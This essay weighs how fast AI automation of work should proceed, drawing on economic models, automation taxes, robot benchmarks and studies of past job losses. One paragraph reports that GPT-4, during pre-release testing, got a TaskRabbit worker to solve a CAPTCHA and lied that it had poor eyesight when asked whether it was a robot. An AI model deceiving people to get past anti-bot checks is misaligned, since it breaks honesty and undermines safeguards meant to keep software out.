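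AI can gradually displace people within firms that use both. In one simulation, AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators, and its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A mixed firm starts with the equivalent of 4.58 human specialists and steadily lets them go, with none left once AI's task skills reach about 3.3.

In the other simulation, AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80 to 1.04. At first, all twelve specialists keep their jobs in all-human firms. When coordination reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than the human firms, and specialist employment falls from twelve to zero. Before that point, employment figures show no sign of the coming job losses, and neither would tests of one AI system at a time. Imas and colleagues think AI is still fairly poor at coordinating. They cite a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI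 researcher, attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to cooperation between AI agents.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts, and their economy has only fourteen people in it. In a real economy, firms have different customers, contracts and regulators, so human firms would probably fail at different times and the overall decline would look gradual. But a single industry, such as call centres or translation, could easily lose its human firms all at once. A government that waited for unemployment to rise before slowing automation would then act too late for that industry.

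In the most extreme case, every job in Levy Yeyati's model would disappear on the same day. The queue would start with 31.5 per cent of the workforce and, at the standard capacity, take at least twelve years to clear if nobody gave up.

### Why employers may go too fast

Even a smooth shift can go faster than is good for a country, because employers do not pay the full cost of layoffs. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Here, each new arrival in the queue makes everyone else wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates that one more layoff at the peak of the slower path costs 2.51 years of average earnings, of which the displaced worker bears 1.22 and the other people in the queue bear 1.29. Five years later, the cost to the others is only 0.46. An employer that waited five years would therefore spare them about 0.83 of a year's earnings, or roughly $60,000 on the American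 figures he uses, but it has no reason to wait. If capacity were twice as large, the cost to others at the peak would be 0.31, which is another argument for building the system early.

Displaced workers also tend to run short of cash before they find new work. Suppose a clerk earning $45,000 loses her job to software, lives on $20,000 while she retrains, and later earns $40,000. She would like to borrow against her later wage, but banks rarely lend to people without jobs. An extra thousand dollars is therefore worth much more to her while she retrains than afterwards. In deciding when to automate, her employer compares present and future profits at the market interest rate and ignores how much more she needs the money while she retrains.

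*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) uses a model fitted to American wages since 1980. In the model, firms automate too soon, even by the standards of a government that cares about efficiency but not equality. The best policy is a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and fades to roughly nothing by year 25. The tax lengthens the half-life of automation, the time it takes to get halfway, from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80 per cent rise in consumption. By the same measure, other workers lose 0.19 per cent, new generations lose 0.08 per cent and the country as a whole gains 0.20 per cent.

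These numbers are small, and the estimate of the overall gain has fallen since Beraja and Zorzi (2022), a working paper with the same title, put it at 4 per cent, twenty times the published figure. The mechanism is plausible, since people who lose their jobs do struggle to borrow, but a government should not rely on it to justify a long delay. Cash would help the same workers more directly. To help them as much as the tax does, the government would have to give the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000. Beraja and Zorzi think this would cost vastly more in total than the United States now budgets for workers who lose out to foreign trade.

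Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, are more concerned with lost customers. In an illustration with invented figures, ten firms sell to the same public. A worker costs $50,000 a year and an AI system that does her job costs $30,000, so replacing her saves $20,000. She used to spend 80 per cent of her income on these firms' products, and she recovers only 30 per cent of her pay through a new job or benefits, so the firms together lose $28,000 in sales. The firm that laid her off bears a tenth of that loss, $2,800, which is far less than it saved. Every firm has the same incentive, and once each has replaced one worker, each has saved $20,000 and lost $28,000 in sales.

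Even if all the firms foresaw this, they would still automate, because each does better by automating no matter what the others do. An agreement to hold back would collapse for the same reason. In the model, a basic income does not change the decision, because people receive it whether or not they have lost their jobs. A tax on profits does not change it either, because the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms help somewhat. The full remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rival firms lose as a result, which is $25,200 in this example.

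Much of this depends on what owners do with their extra profits. In the basic version of the model, they spend none of them on the sector's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that if owners saved the money instead, interest rates would normally fall until someone borrowed and spent it, so demand would move elsewhere in the economy rather than disappear. The trap therefore arises only if something prevents this, such as interest rates already close to zero. The model also covers a single period, so it shows that firms automate too much at a given moment and bears on speed only indirectly. As displaced workers found new jobs, the lost sales would shrink, and so would the right tax. The trap is a weaker reason for slowing down than the queue or the lack of credit, though it could become a strong one in a slump.

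### Taxes that fade

Lehr and Restrepo add that a fast shift can be unfair even when it wastes nothing, because the losses fall on a minority. Their example is the automation of routine jobs in American offices, shops, factories and transport after 1985. By 2007, the wages of workers who held such jobs in 1985 had grown 16 per cent more slowly than those of similar workers elsewhere. In the model fitted to these facts, only about 2.7 per cent of the affected workers move to an unaffected occupation each year. Automation in the model leaves workers in affected jobs 1 to 3 per cent worse off and everyone else about 8 per cent better off.

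Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best response would have been a temporary tax on the new technology, starting at 7 to 16 per cent depending on whether workers can save, borrow and share risks. The tax would have turned the affected workers' loss into a gain, while everyone else would have lost 1 to 2 points. It would fade as workers left the threatened jobs, because it would eventually hold back production without helping anyone.

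Direct payments would be better than a tax on automation if a government could tell who had lost out to a machine, but it usually sees only that someone's income is low, not why. A general rise in benefits therefore also goes to people who simply work less. A tax on automation raises wages only in the threatened occupations, but it also gives workers less reason to leave them. The more readily workers would move, the sooner the tax should end, and if they respond strongly enough, the government should later subsidise the machines.

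If workers are able to save, the best policy in the model is to hold the technology back almost entirely for about five years and then allow it, which gives workers a notice period. A data-entry clerk who knew that her job would go in six years could save and train for something else while still earning. She might then avoid a wait for a new job, or at least have savings to live on during it. This seems to me the most attractive way to slow down, because it uses the delay to prepare people. But it works only if they believe the announcement and know which jobs will go, and forecasts of what AI will do next have been poor.

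### What waiting costs

Slowing down gives up whatever the machines would have produced in the meantime. In Levy Yeyati's model, the faster path's six extra years of benefit are worth about 43 per cent of one year's output if AI raises output by 7.2 per cent, and three years' output if it raises output by 50 per cent. The losses in the queue do not necessarily grow in proportion to the gain, so for a given number of lost jobs, a delay gives up more when AI can do more. The founders of Mechanize expect full automation to raise output tenfold, and this is the strongest part of their case for automating "as soon as possible".

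None of these economists proposes to stop automation. They favour a tax of 5 to 16 per cent, lasting a decade or two, on using machines rather than on inventing them. A small tax on use deters only the firms that would have gained little from the machines, so the country loses little output, and the government can hand the revenue to households. Slower invention makes the machines less useful to every firm and raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if the technology behind routine automation had advanced 50 per cent more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower, even with no tax on its use. They add in their slides that once the right taxes are in place, faster invention is always welcome. A government that preferred the slower path could use the tax to copy it.

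This reasoning assumes the government will set the tax well for each occupation and then remove it. It also leaves out reasons for slowing invention that are unrelated to jobs, such as the danger of the technology itself.

Governments may have political reasons to move faster than economic models recommend. Colombia cut its average tariffs, including surcharges and other barriers, by about 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that it should have kept a quarter of the original protection until 2000, because workers left the exposed industries at only about 3 per cent a year. The sudden cut would have been justified if they had left at 20 per cent a year. The government had planned a gradual reform, but it sped up because it feared that opponents would stop the process halfway and that firms would not adapt. A temporary tax on automation would face a similar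 political risk, since the people it protected would have good reason to try to make it permanent.

Rivalry between countries is another reason for speed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in one country could push the use of AI abroad, and they suggest that countries act together or tax imports, as some already do for carbon. If Britain taxed automated call centres, for example, British firms could buy the same service from an automated centre in Ireland. The British operators would still lose their jobs, and Britain would lose the tax revenue. A tax on robots that clean hospitals would work much better, because the hospitals cannot move abroad. AI is taking over computer work before physical work, so one country's attempt to slow the shift would be least effective in the occupations where it is needed first.

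Slowing invention in one country has the same weakness, since firms there could still buy systems that rivals had built. But if every government accepts this argument, all of them will go faster than any of them would choose, like the ten firms in the layoff example. The argument therefore supports an agreement between countries more than it supports a race.

### When there is nowhere to move to

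These arguments for a slower shift mostly assume that displaced workers have other jobs to go to. In Levy Yeyati's model, people permanently do 65 per cent of the work, and every displaced worker either finds a job within that share or gives up. Beraja and Zorzi's model includes an occupation that is never automated, and in Lehr and Restrepo's, workers move to jobs whose wages are rising. Full automation would remove all of these jobs. In Levy Yeyati's model, raising the automated share from 25 to 45 per cent more than doubles the gain that the faster path must deliver, but that trend does not extend to 100 per cent, because retraining would then have no purpose.

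The difficulty starts well before that, because if machines keep learning, a translator who retrains as a paralegal may have to join the queue again three years later. Levy Yeyati counts each person once, so he leaves out repeat retraining, which would make the queue longer and the wait less worthwhile.

Full automation would also shrink the losses that these models attribute to a fast shift. Measured by output, most of those losses are what people would have produced if they had not given up looking for work. Once a machine can do a person's next job as cheaply as she can, the country loses little output when she stays at home, though she still loses her income and whatever else work gave her. In what Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the post-labour limit, the automation tax has nothing left to correct, and a basic income paid out of profits becomes the main policy.

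A country might take many years to reach that limit, and for some of those years displaced workers could still find other jobs. Because AI is taking over cognitive work first, many of the remaining jobs would be physical. Office workers would then queue for jobs in places like building sites and care homes, and adjustment capacity would depend on how many accountants, for example, could become electricians, and how quickly.

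## The period in which people may be left with manual work

Accountants would need to become electricians only if machines learned accountancy well before they learned to wire a house. AI has advanced in that order so far, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who study the effects of advanced AI, gives several reasons to expect this to continue. Offices record how people do tasks in documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, whereas recording how a plumber frees a stuck joint takes money and equipment. Computer work also avoids physical complications such as wet floors and missing screws. And AI is improving faster than robots are. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI programs double in efficiency every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that each doubling in robot technology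 takes one to four years.

Copying software is also much quicker than building machines. A company that has trained a good AI accountant can run millions of copies as soon as it has the chips, while one that had designed a perfect robot electrician would need years to build millions of them.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, doubts that AI's ability to do physical work will lag behind its ability to do office work for long. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because those jobs together already require real-time control and a grasp of how objects move. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think. If Binder is right, machines may learn physical work at about the same time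 as the last of the office work, and people would do manual work only until there were enough robots.

### People as the hands of AI systems

Davidson and Hadshar divide the automation of physical work into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct people who do the physical work. In the second, robots replace those people and build more robots. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that a fully automated industry could at first double it in about a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines whose number might double in days or weeks. By then people would no longer be needed for physical work, so only the first stage is relevant to what they would do for a living.

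AI-directed manual work could start early because it needs better AI but not better robots. Workers would wear a phone or other device with a camera and microphone. The AI could tell a former bank clerk fitting a boiler which valve to close, and stop her if she reached for the wrong one. It could also compare thousands of such jobs to find a better method, and change the plan for a whole building site when a delivery was late. Davidson and Hadshar expect many people to do this work because their cognitive work would no longer be useful.

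*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. A forum version of the paper says this could happen within a few years.

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
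| More manual workers | About 2 times | Former office workers switch to physical jobs |

The three factors multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten. They call the piece a "rough research note". Each factor looks high. The best bricklayer may owe her speed to strength, stamina and twenty years of practice, and an earpiece can supply only knowledge. The people who switch would also be beginners, many of them middle-aged, so the average worker might start worse than today's.

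The threefold gain from organisation is the least certain. A top firm may be productive because it has better machines, a better site or customers who will pay more, and good advice cannot give its rivals any of these. It may also have hired the best workers, in which case the first two factors partly overlap.

Doubling the number of workers doubles output only if they also have twice as many diggers, ovens and lorries. If wages are 60 per cent of output, as in Levy Yeyati's model, the standard formula implies that twice the workers with the same equipment would produce only about 1.5 times as much. If each factor were 1.5 instead, the total gain would be about 3.4-fold, which is still huge but much less than tenfold.

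### What the work would pay

Take an invented country where 50 million manual workers earn $20 an hour and 50 million office workers join them. Suppose the elasticity of demand for manual labour is 1.5, meaning that employers hire about 1.5 per cent more people when the wage falls by 1 per cent. If *D* is how much demand has grown and *N* is how much the number of workers has grown, the new wage is:

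wage = $20 × (*D* / *N*)^(1/1.5)

If the number of workers doubles and demand for them does not grow, the wage falls by 37 per cent, from $20 to $12.60. It returns to $20 once employers want twice as many workers at that wage as they did before. That takes 35 years if demand grows 2 per cent a year, about seven years at 10 per cent, and about four at 18 per cent, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

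AI direction complicates this because it would also make each worker more productive. If the elasticity is above 1, customers respond to cheaper work by buying so much more of it that the wage rises with productivity. If everyone became six times as productive, as Davidson and Hadshar's first two factors imply, the wage would be about $22.90 even with twice as many workers. Productivity would have to quadruple for the wage to break even. With the more modest factors of 1.5 each, workers would be 2.25 times as productive and the wage would be $16.50.

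The result changes if demand is less responsive to price. People might buy many more houses if houses were cheap, but they can eat only so many meals. With an elasticity of 0.75, the same sixfold gain would cut the wage to about $4.40, although food and housing would also cost less. Nobody knows the elasticity for changes this large, and it would differ between building and cooking.

The formula also assumes that workers receive the value of what they produce. If an AI supplies the knowledge through an earpiece, an employer can replace one worker with another in a day, and the company that owns the AI can charge for its advice. Experienced tradespeople would have the most to lose. An electrician now earns more than a labourer because few people can do her job, but former clerks could do much of it with AI direction.

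Binder argues that the first few years could be good for manual workers, because investors would want robots, factories and power stations as fast as possible and would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He thinks the number of people working in factories might rise during the boom. Wages for physical work could therefore peak shortly before robots undercut them, and a 45-year-old who borrowed money at that point for a three-year apprenticeship could finish it after wages had fallen.

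### Taking instructions from software

Software already manages some manual workers. Ride-hailing apps assign drivers their next trip, set the fare and can suspend them, and large warehouses track how quickly staff scan each item. Researchers call this algorithmic management. It mostly assigns tasks and measures performance, whereas the systems that Davidson and Hadshar imagine would also teach workers. Those systems would have far more information about each worker, since they depend on constantly recording what she does.

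AI systems have also got people to do things for them in a few early cases. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers had it ask a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, where people restocked the shelves at the model's request. Binder compares this to watching a child run a lemonade stand. These cases are too small to show what AI would be like as a large-scale employer, but the first raises the question of whether workers would know that their employer was an AI.

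Having AI direct manual workers could improve some jobs. A system that detects a loose scaffold can warn everyone at once, and a beginner who gets good instructions can earn a full wage sooner, which would shorten the queues for retraining. But an electrician who only turns the screws she is told to turn faces the same achievement gap as the radiologist who signs off a machine's diagnosis, and she may have become an electrician to escape that gap.

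Whether workers could refuse the worst of this depends on the law and on how easily they could leave. A 2024 European Union directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who finds work through a platform. It does not cover ordinary employees in a warehouse or on a building site. Few people would turn down a job because of the camera if ten former office workers were waiting for every opening.

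### Who would have to switch, and for how long

The speed of the shift affects how many people must change to manual work mid-career. Suppose careers in the same invented country last 40 years, so 1.25 million office workers retire each year, and the young people who would have replaced them go straight into physical jobs.

| All office jobs disappear over | Office workers who retire in that time | Office workers who must switch | Switching each year |
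|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.25 million | 43.75 million | 8.75 million |
| 15 years | 18.75 million | 31.25 million | 2.1 million |
| 30 years | 37.5 million | 12.5 million | 0.4 million |

A 20-year-old who becomes a roofer instead of an accountant loses something, but much less than an accountant who has to become a roofer at 50. Some people could not make the change at all because of age, illness or disability. If the shift were slow, most of them would retire on a pension before they had to change jobs, but if it were fast, the country would have to support them.

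How long people spend in manual work depends on how far robots lag behind office software. Suppose robots can replace manual workers ten years after office jobs start to disappear, and demand for manual labour grows by 2 per cent a year. If the office jobs disappear over five years, there are twice as many manual workers by year ten, and their wage is 28 per cent lower than at the start. If the office jobs disappear over thirty years, a third have gone by year ten, and the manual wage is 6 per cent lower. In the slower case, most office workers never crowd into manual work, because robots can do it before their office jobs disappear.

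If robots were also held back until year 60, former office workers and their children would spend decades in physical jobs. Steady growth would have reversed most of the damage to their wages, but few of them would have chosen the work. Slowing office automation therefore shortens this period, while slowing robots lengthens it. Governments may be tempted to slow robots rather than office software, since robots are easier to tax than software that runs abroad. A tax on cleaning robots would please the cleaners it protected, but would leave more people cleaning for longer.

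### How close the robots are

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that at the start of this year robots were delivering food, carrying goods and picking varied items in warehouses, with success rates above 99 per cent in the best cases. Most other handling and assembly was still in the laboratory. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people and rarely coped with unfamiliar objects or places. None had tried to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, and in the closest attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a person drove the screws.

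Progress has been much faster since September. The robotics company XDOF tests AI systems on sixteen tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task thirty times. The Chinese report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) records a rise in the average success rate from 19.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No AI had done either before in this test, and all 143 earlier attempts at the shirt had failed. People mostly use these general models for office work and programming, so the results support Binder's view that ability with machines comes along with other abilities.

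Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests language models on a simulated humanoid. Each model gets five practice attempts at a task and then ten scored attempts in new rooms, with only its own notes and code to help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. The models did badly at household work. In 90 attempts, they got a total of five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Robots may be ready for factory bench work some years before they can clean a flat, so former office workers might have to look for jobs in homes and care rather than in factories.

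Factory trials support the same conclusion. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. A humanoid running it picked metal brackets out of bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany and put them in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which adds that Google did not disclose the number of trials or the pace of the line. If the 96 per cent applies to each bracket, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would get 20 wrong. This success rate is well below the 99 per cent or more that the best warehouse systems achieve, but high enough for one person to supervise several robots.

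Manual workers may keep their jobs for a while after robots are able to replace them, because the computing that robots need is expensive. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-testing firm Playground, reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a test on real robots. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, or $230 an hour. If the pace since September lasts another year, Playground expects the success rate to reach nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. If progress returns to its average over the past two years, it expects about a quarter. The slower projection deserves at least as much weight, because the faster one extends less than three months of data, and much of the gain in that period came from two model releases eight days apart. Even at $12 for three minutes, computing would cost about $240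 an hour, compared with $30 for a person on that wage, but the price of computing for any given ability has been falling quickly.

There would still be too few robots. Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The companion essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, starts from today's economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods and few robots. It assumes that machines can replace every worker from the first day, that living standards don't fall and that factories run day and night. Under these assumptions, the number of robots passes 20 million in about year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. With realistic construction delays, energy supply takes four to five years to double for the first time.

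A robot that never stops works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee. Twenty million robots could replace about 84 million workers if they were as fast as people, or about 28 million if they worked at a third of the speed. The United States has about 170 million workers of all kinds, so robots could replace most of its manual workers between year four and year eight. This would take longer in a real economy, because the calculation assumes that a perfect planner chooses every investment. The first robots would also go to building more robots, because that earns the highest return, and Binder points out that his growth figures do not depend on replacing babysitters.

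A reasonable estimate from this evidence is that people would go on doing most factory, warehouse and building work for five to ten years after AI could do nearly all office work, and most care and household work for longer. Both estimates could be badly wrong. The first combines a few months of test results with a model that has never been tested against a real boom, and the second is based on little more than robots having unloaded some dishwashers.

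### Robots at once, or hardly at all

The period could be much shorter if factories start making robots in large numbers before AI finishes with office work. Binder's companion essay cites an Epoch AI analysis that found it plausible for companies to make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. At that rate, there would be tens of millions of robots by the early 2030s that could do more once their software improved. An office worker might then lose her job only a year or two before an electrician did, so she would have little reason to retrain as one. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a better than even chance that AI will be able to sustain itself without any people within ten years, which would require machines to do the physical work too. She calls this a late milestone, and suggests forecasting how many people an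 AI would need if it had all the knowledge and could simply direct them.

In the opposite case, physical work stays human for decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that robot makers hardly try to copy, with some 17,000 sensors in the skin of the hand. But another roboticist designed tests for humanoids that he thought would need a sense of force, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, and robots passed them within months by sight alone. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). Still, someone who repairs a pipe behind a wall cannot see it, and every old building is different.

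Economic history also gives some support to the slow case. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) conclude from very preliminary figures on American industries that most past productivity growth came from machines getting better, and that growth is restrained as automation spreads by "weak links", tasks that improve slowly and that everything else depends on. If connecting cables in tight spaces stayed a human job, a country with unlimited software and steel could still build only as many power stations as its electricians could wire.

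Binder answers that workers freed from other tasks could do the ones machines can't. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That is a good reason to expect fast growth, but it also means that nearly everyone who works would do the few jobs that are hardest to automate, many of them in awkward places. The pay might be excellent, because everything else would depend on those jobs, and a government could use some of the new wealth to let older and weaker people stop working. For everyone else, the questions of who should do the work and whether to share it by pay or by rota would last a whole career instead of a few years.

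## What job losses, past and present, show about speed

Economists have used decades of tax and payroll data to follow people who lost their jobs. These records partly show what an accountant would lose by having to become an electrician. Some trades shrank within a few years and others over half a century, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether speed matters.

### What a lost job costs

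*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, uses quarterly wage records from Pennsylvania, where steelmaking collapsed in the early 1980s. It compares long-serving workers who kept their jobs with workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left a firm that had shed 30 per cent or more of its staff. The paper looks at shrinking firms because people who leave a healthy one may have found a better job or done their work badly, which would distort the comparison.

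The displaced workers' earnings started to fall behind about three years before they lost their jobs, probably because struggling firms cut hours and overtime first. Their earnings then dropped sharply, recovered a little and stayed about 25 per cent below what they would otherwise have been. A machinist on $40,000 would still be losing $10,000 a year long after finding new work. The losses varied little by age or sex. The true loss was probably larger, because the sample left out anyone who had no earnings in a calendar year, including people who gave up work for good.

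Any laid-off worker can lose pay that came with seniority or with knowing one particular plant, and automation adds a further loss. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how fast each occupation was changing, and attributed 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technology. The old occupation usually still existed, but its new vacancies required skills the laid-off workers lacked, so they took worse-paid jobs that used the skills they had. If AI changed most occupations at once, workers would have fewer such jobs to move into.

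How much workers lose when they are laid off depends as much on the state of the labour market as on their own history. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. Over twenty years, with later losses given less weight, these men lost 1.4 years of their previous earnings if unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. The lower figure is close to the 1.22 years that a displaced worker loses at the worst point of the slower path in Levy Yeyati's model.

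A fast shift would put many people out of work at once, presumably moving them from the first group towards the second. But a recession is an imperfect stand-in for automation. In a recession, customers spend less and nearly every kind of employer stops hiring, whereas an automation boom could leave builders and electricians in great demand. On the other hand, recessions end and some of the old jobs come back. The evidence therefore supports the claim that each job loss costs more when many happen together, but the doubling is specific to recessions.

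### Deaths after a plant closes

Job loss also kills some people. *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen, 2012) used records of everyone in Denmark from 1980 to 2006 to compare men with steady careers whose workplace closed with similar men whose workplace stayed open. A closure removes healthy and sick workers alike, so illness cannot explain who lost a job. The men whose workplace closed were 79 per cent more likely to die in the first year, and 11 per cent more likely to die over twenty years. Circulatory disease, suicide and alcohol contributed.

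The first-year figure looks very large because few men of working age die in any given year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 in 1,000 men would normally die in a year and 100 in 1,000 over twenty years. Job loss would then add about 2 deaths per 1,000 men in the first year and 11 over all twenty years, or about 11,000 early deaths among a million displaced men.

Denmark has generous unemployment benefits and spends heavily on retraining, so a country cannot count on money alone to prevent this. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, found a similar pattern where benefits were much lower. Men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs had death rates 50 to 100 per cent higher in the following year, and 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later.

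Other results are less alarming. An earlier Danish study by Browning, Anne Møller Danø and Heinesen (2006) found no rise in hospital admissions for stress-related disease. In Sweden, Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie (2009) found that men's mortality rose by 44 per cent in the first four years after a closure, but found no clear effect on women's. The evidence that job loss raises mortality is therefore good for men with long careers and weak for everyone else.

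In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) conclude from studies of mass layoffs and plant closures that unemployment itself damages mental health. The harm goes beyond what the lost income explains, and it grows the longer a person is out of work. If a fast shift left people waiting four years for a new job and a slow one left them waiting one year, the fast shift would probably do more harm to each person, as well as leaving more people out of work at once.

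### When the exchange went automatic overnight

Telephone operating is the clearest historical case of a machine taking over a job. Around 1920 it was one of the most common jobs for young American women. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) studied what happened as the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of its network between 1920 and 1940. The company usually converted a city's exchange in a single night, after long preparation, and converted different cities in different years. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare cities that had just changed over with cities that had not. This comparison also removes the effect of the Depression to the extent that it hit both groups.

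After a changeover, the number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Yet young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have jobs as those before them, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. But women who were operators at the time of the changeover were more likely than operators elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

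The sudden loss of most telephone operator jobs in a city did lasting damage to the operators and almost none to those who came after them. The case makes rapid automation look better than it should, because operators made up only about 2 per cent of employment among young women and clerical work was expanding in the same cities. The national changeover also took until the 1970s, so at any time most of the country was hiring as usual, whereas AI could reach every city's call centres in the same month.

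### Trades that faded

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Per-Anders Edin, Tiernan Evans and colleagues, 2023) examines slower declines. It compares Swedes who in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank severely, such as typesetting, with people in other occupations who had similar education, earnings and, for men, scores on army conscription tests. Between 1986 and 2013, the workers in declining occupations earned 2 to 5 per cent less in total. Those who had been among the worst paid in their occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent.

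The 25 per cent loss in Pennsylvania is five to ten times the Swedish one, but the two figures measure different things. The Pennsylvanian figure covers only people who lost a job, while the Swedish one averages over everybody in the occupation, including those who kept their jobs until they retired. If one typesetter in six lost 25 per cent of her earnings and the other five lost nothing, the average loss would be about 4 per cent, which is within the Swedish range. The average loss under slow decline may have been small because few people had to leave, and those who did may have fared no better than the Pennsylvanian workers. Sweden also paid for a great deal of retraining, which may have reduced the losses. Even so, slow decline has a real advantage, because much of the shrinking can happen through retirement and fewer people have to leave.

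### The China shock

Imports from China hit American factories much faster. Chinese goods rose from 0.6 per cent of American spending in 1991 to 4.6 per cent in 2007. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the country into 722 local labour markets and compared those that made goods China had started to export, such as furniture and toys, with those that did not. To exclude other causes of job losses, such as Americans buying less furniture, they used China's sales to eight other rich countries to predict each area's exposure to Chinese imports.

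They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period to Chinese competition. In the exposed areas, unemployment and disability claims rose, wages fell outside the factories too, and few people moved away. Standard theory had predicted that displaced workers would find other jobs nearby within a few years. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same economists, found that the damage was still visible in 2019, nearly a decade after the growth in imports had levelled off.

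In the later paper *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues (2025) used more detailed records to separate what happened to the exposed areas from what happened to their workers. They found that total employment in those areas more than recovered after 2010. But the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there, mostly in services such as health care and retail. Hardly any of it came from former factory workers changing trades. As with the telephone operators, most of the people who had held the jobs did not adapt.

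The comparison with AI has two weaknesses. There was no slower China shock to compare with the fast one, so the damage may owe as much to the kind of shock as to its speed. Trade also affects a town differently from automation. An American sofa factory that loses out to imports from Guangdong loses sales as well as jobs, and the town loses the factory's orders, whereas a factory that replaces workers with machines stays in the town. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found evidence for this difference. Areas whose work consisted largely of routine tasks, which computers were taking over in the same years, lost mid-level jobs but showed no net fall in employment. AI that runs in a distant data centre and replaces a town's main office employer might have effects closer to those of trade.

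### Coal in Britain and Germany

Britain had about 170 deep coal mines when its miners went on strike in 1984, and about 15 when the government sold the industry ten years later. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing out Coal* (Juan-Pablo Rud, Michael Simmons and colleagues, 2024) estimated that displaced miners lost four to six years' worth of earnings over the following years, compared with 2.8 years' worth for American men displaced in bad economic times. The mining areas also recovered slowly. *Twenty Years On* (Christina Beatty, Stephen Fothergill and Ryan Powell, 2007) found that by 2004 new jobs for men had replaced only about 60 per cent of the lost coal jobs, and that many former miners had left unemployment only by moving on to incapacity benefit.

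West Germany began closing its hard-coal mines in the late 1950s, when they employed about 600,000 people, and the last one shut in December 2018. Subsidies kept the mines open for most of that time. In 2007 the government decided to end the subsidies over eleven years, and the industry promised no compulsory redundancies. Underground workers could stop work at 50 and receive a payment until their pension began, and younger ones moved to other mines or retrained.

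German miners clearly fared better than British miners, but speed was only one of several differences. Germany has spent well over 100 billion euros on coal subsidies since the 1950s. Britain could in principle have closed its pits just as fast and still given its miners the early pensions that German miners received. British miners also lost their jobs after a bitter strike and while unemployment was above 11 per cent. Even with slow closures, unemployment in the Ruhr remained well above the national average, so the subsidies protected miners but not the towns they lived in.

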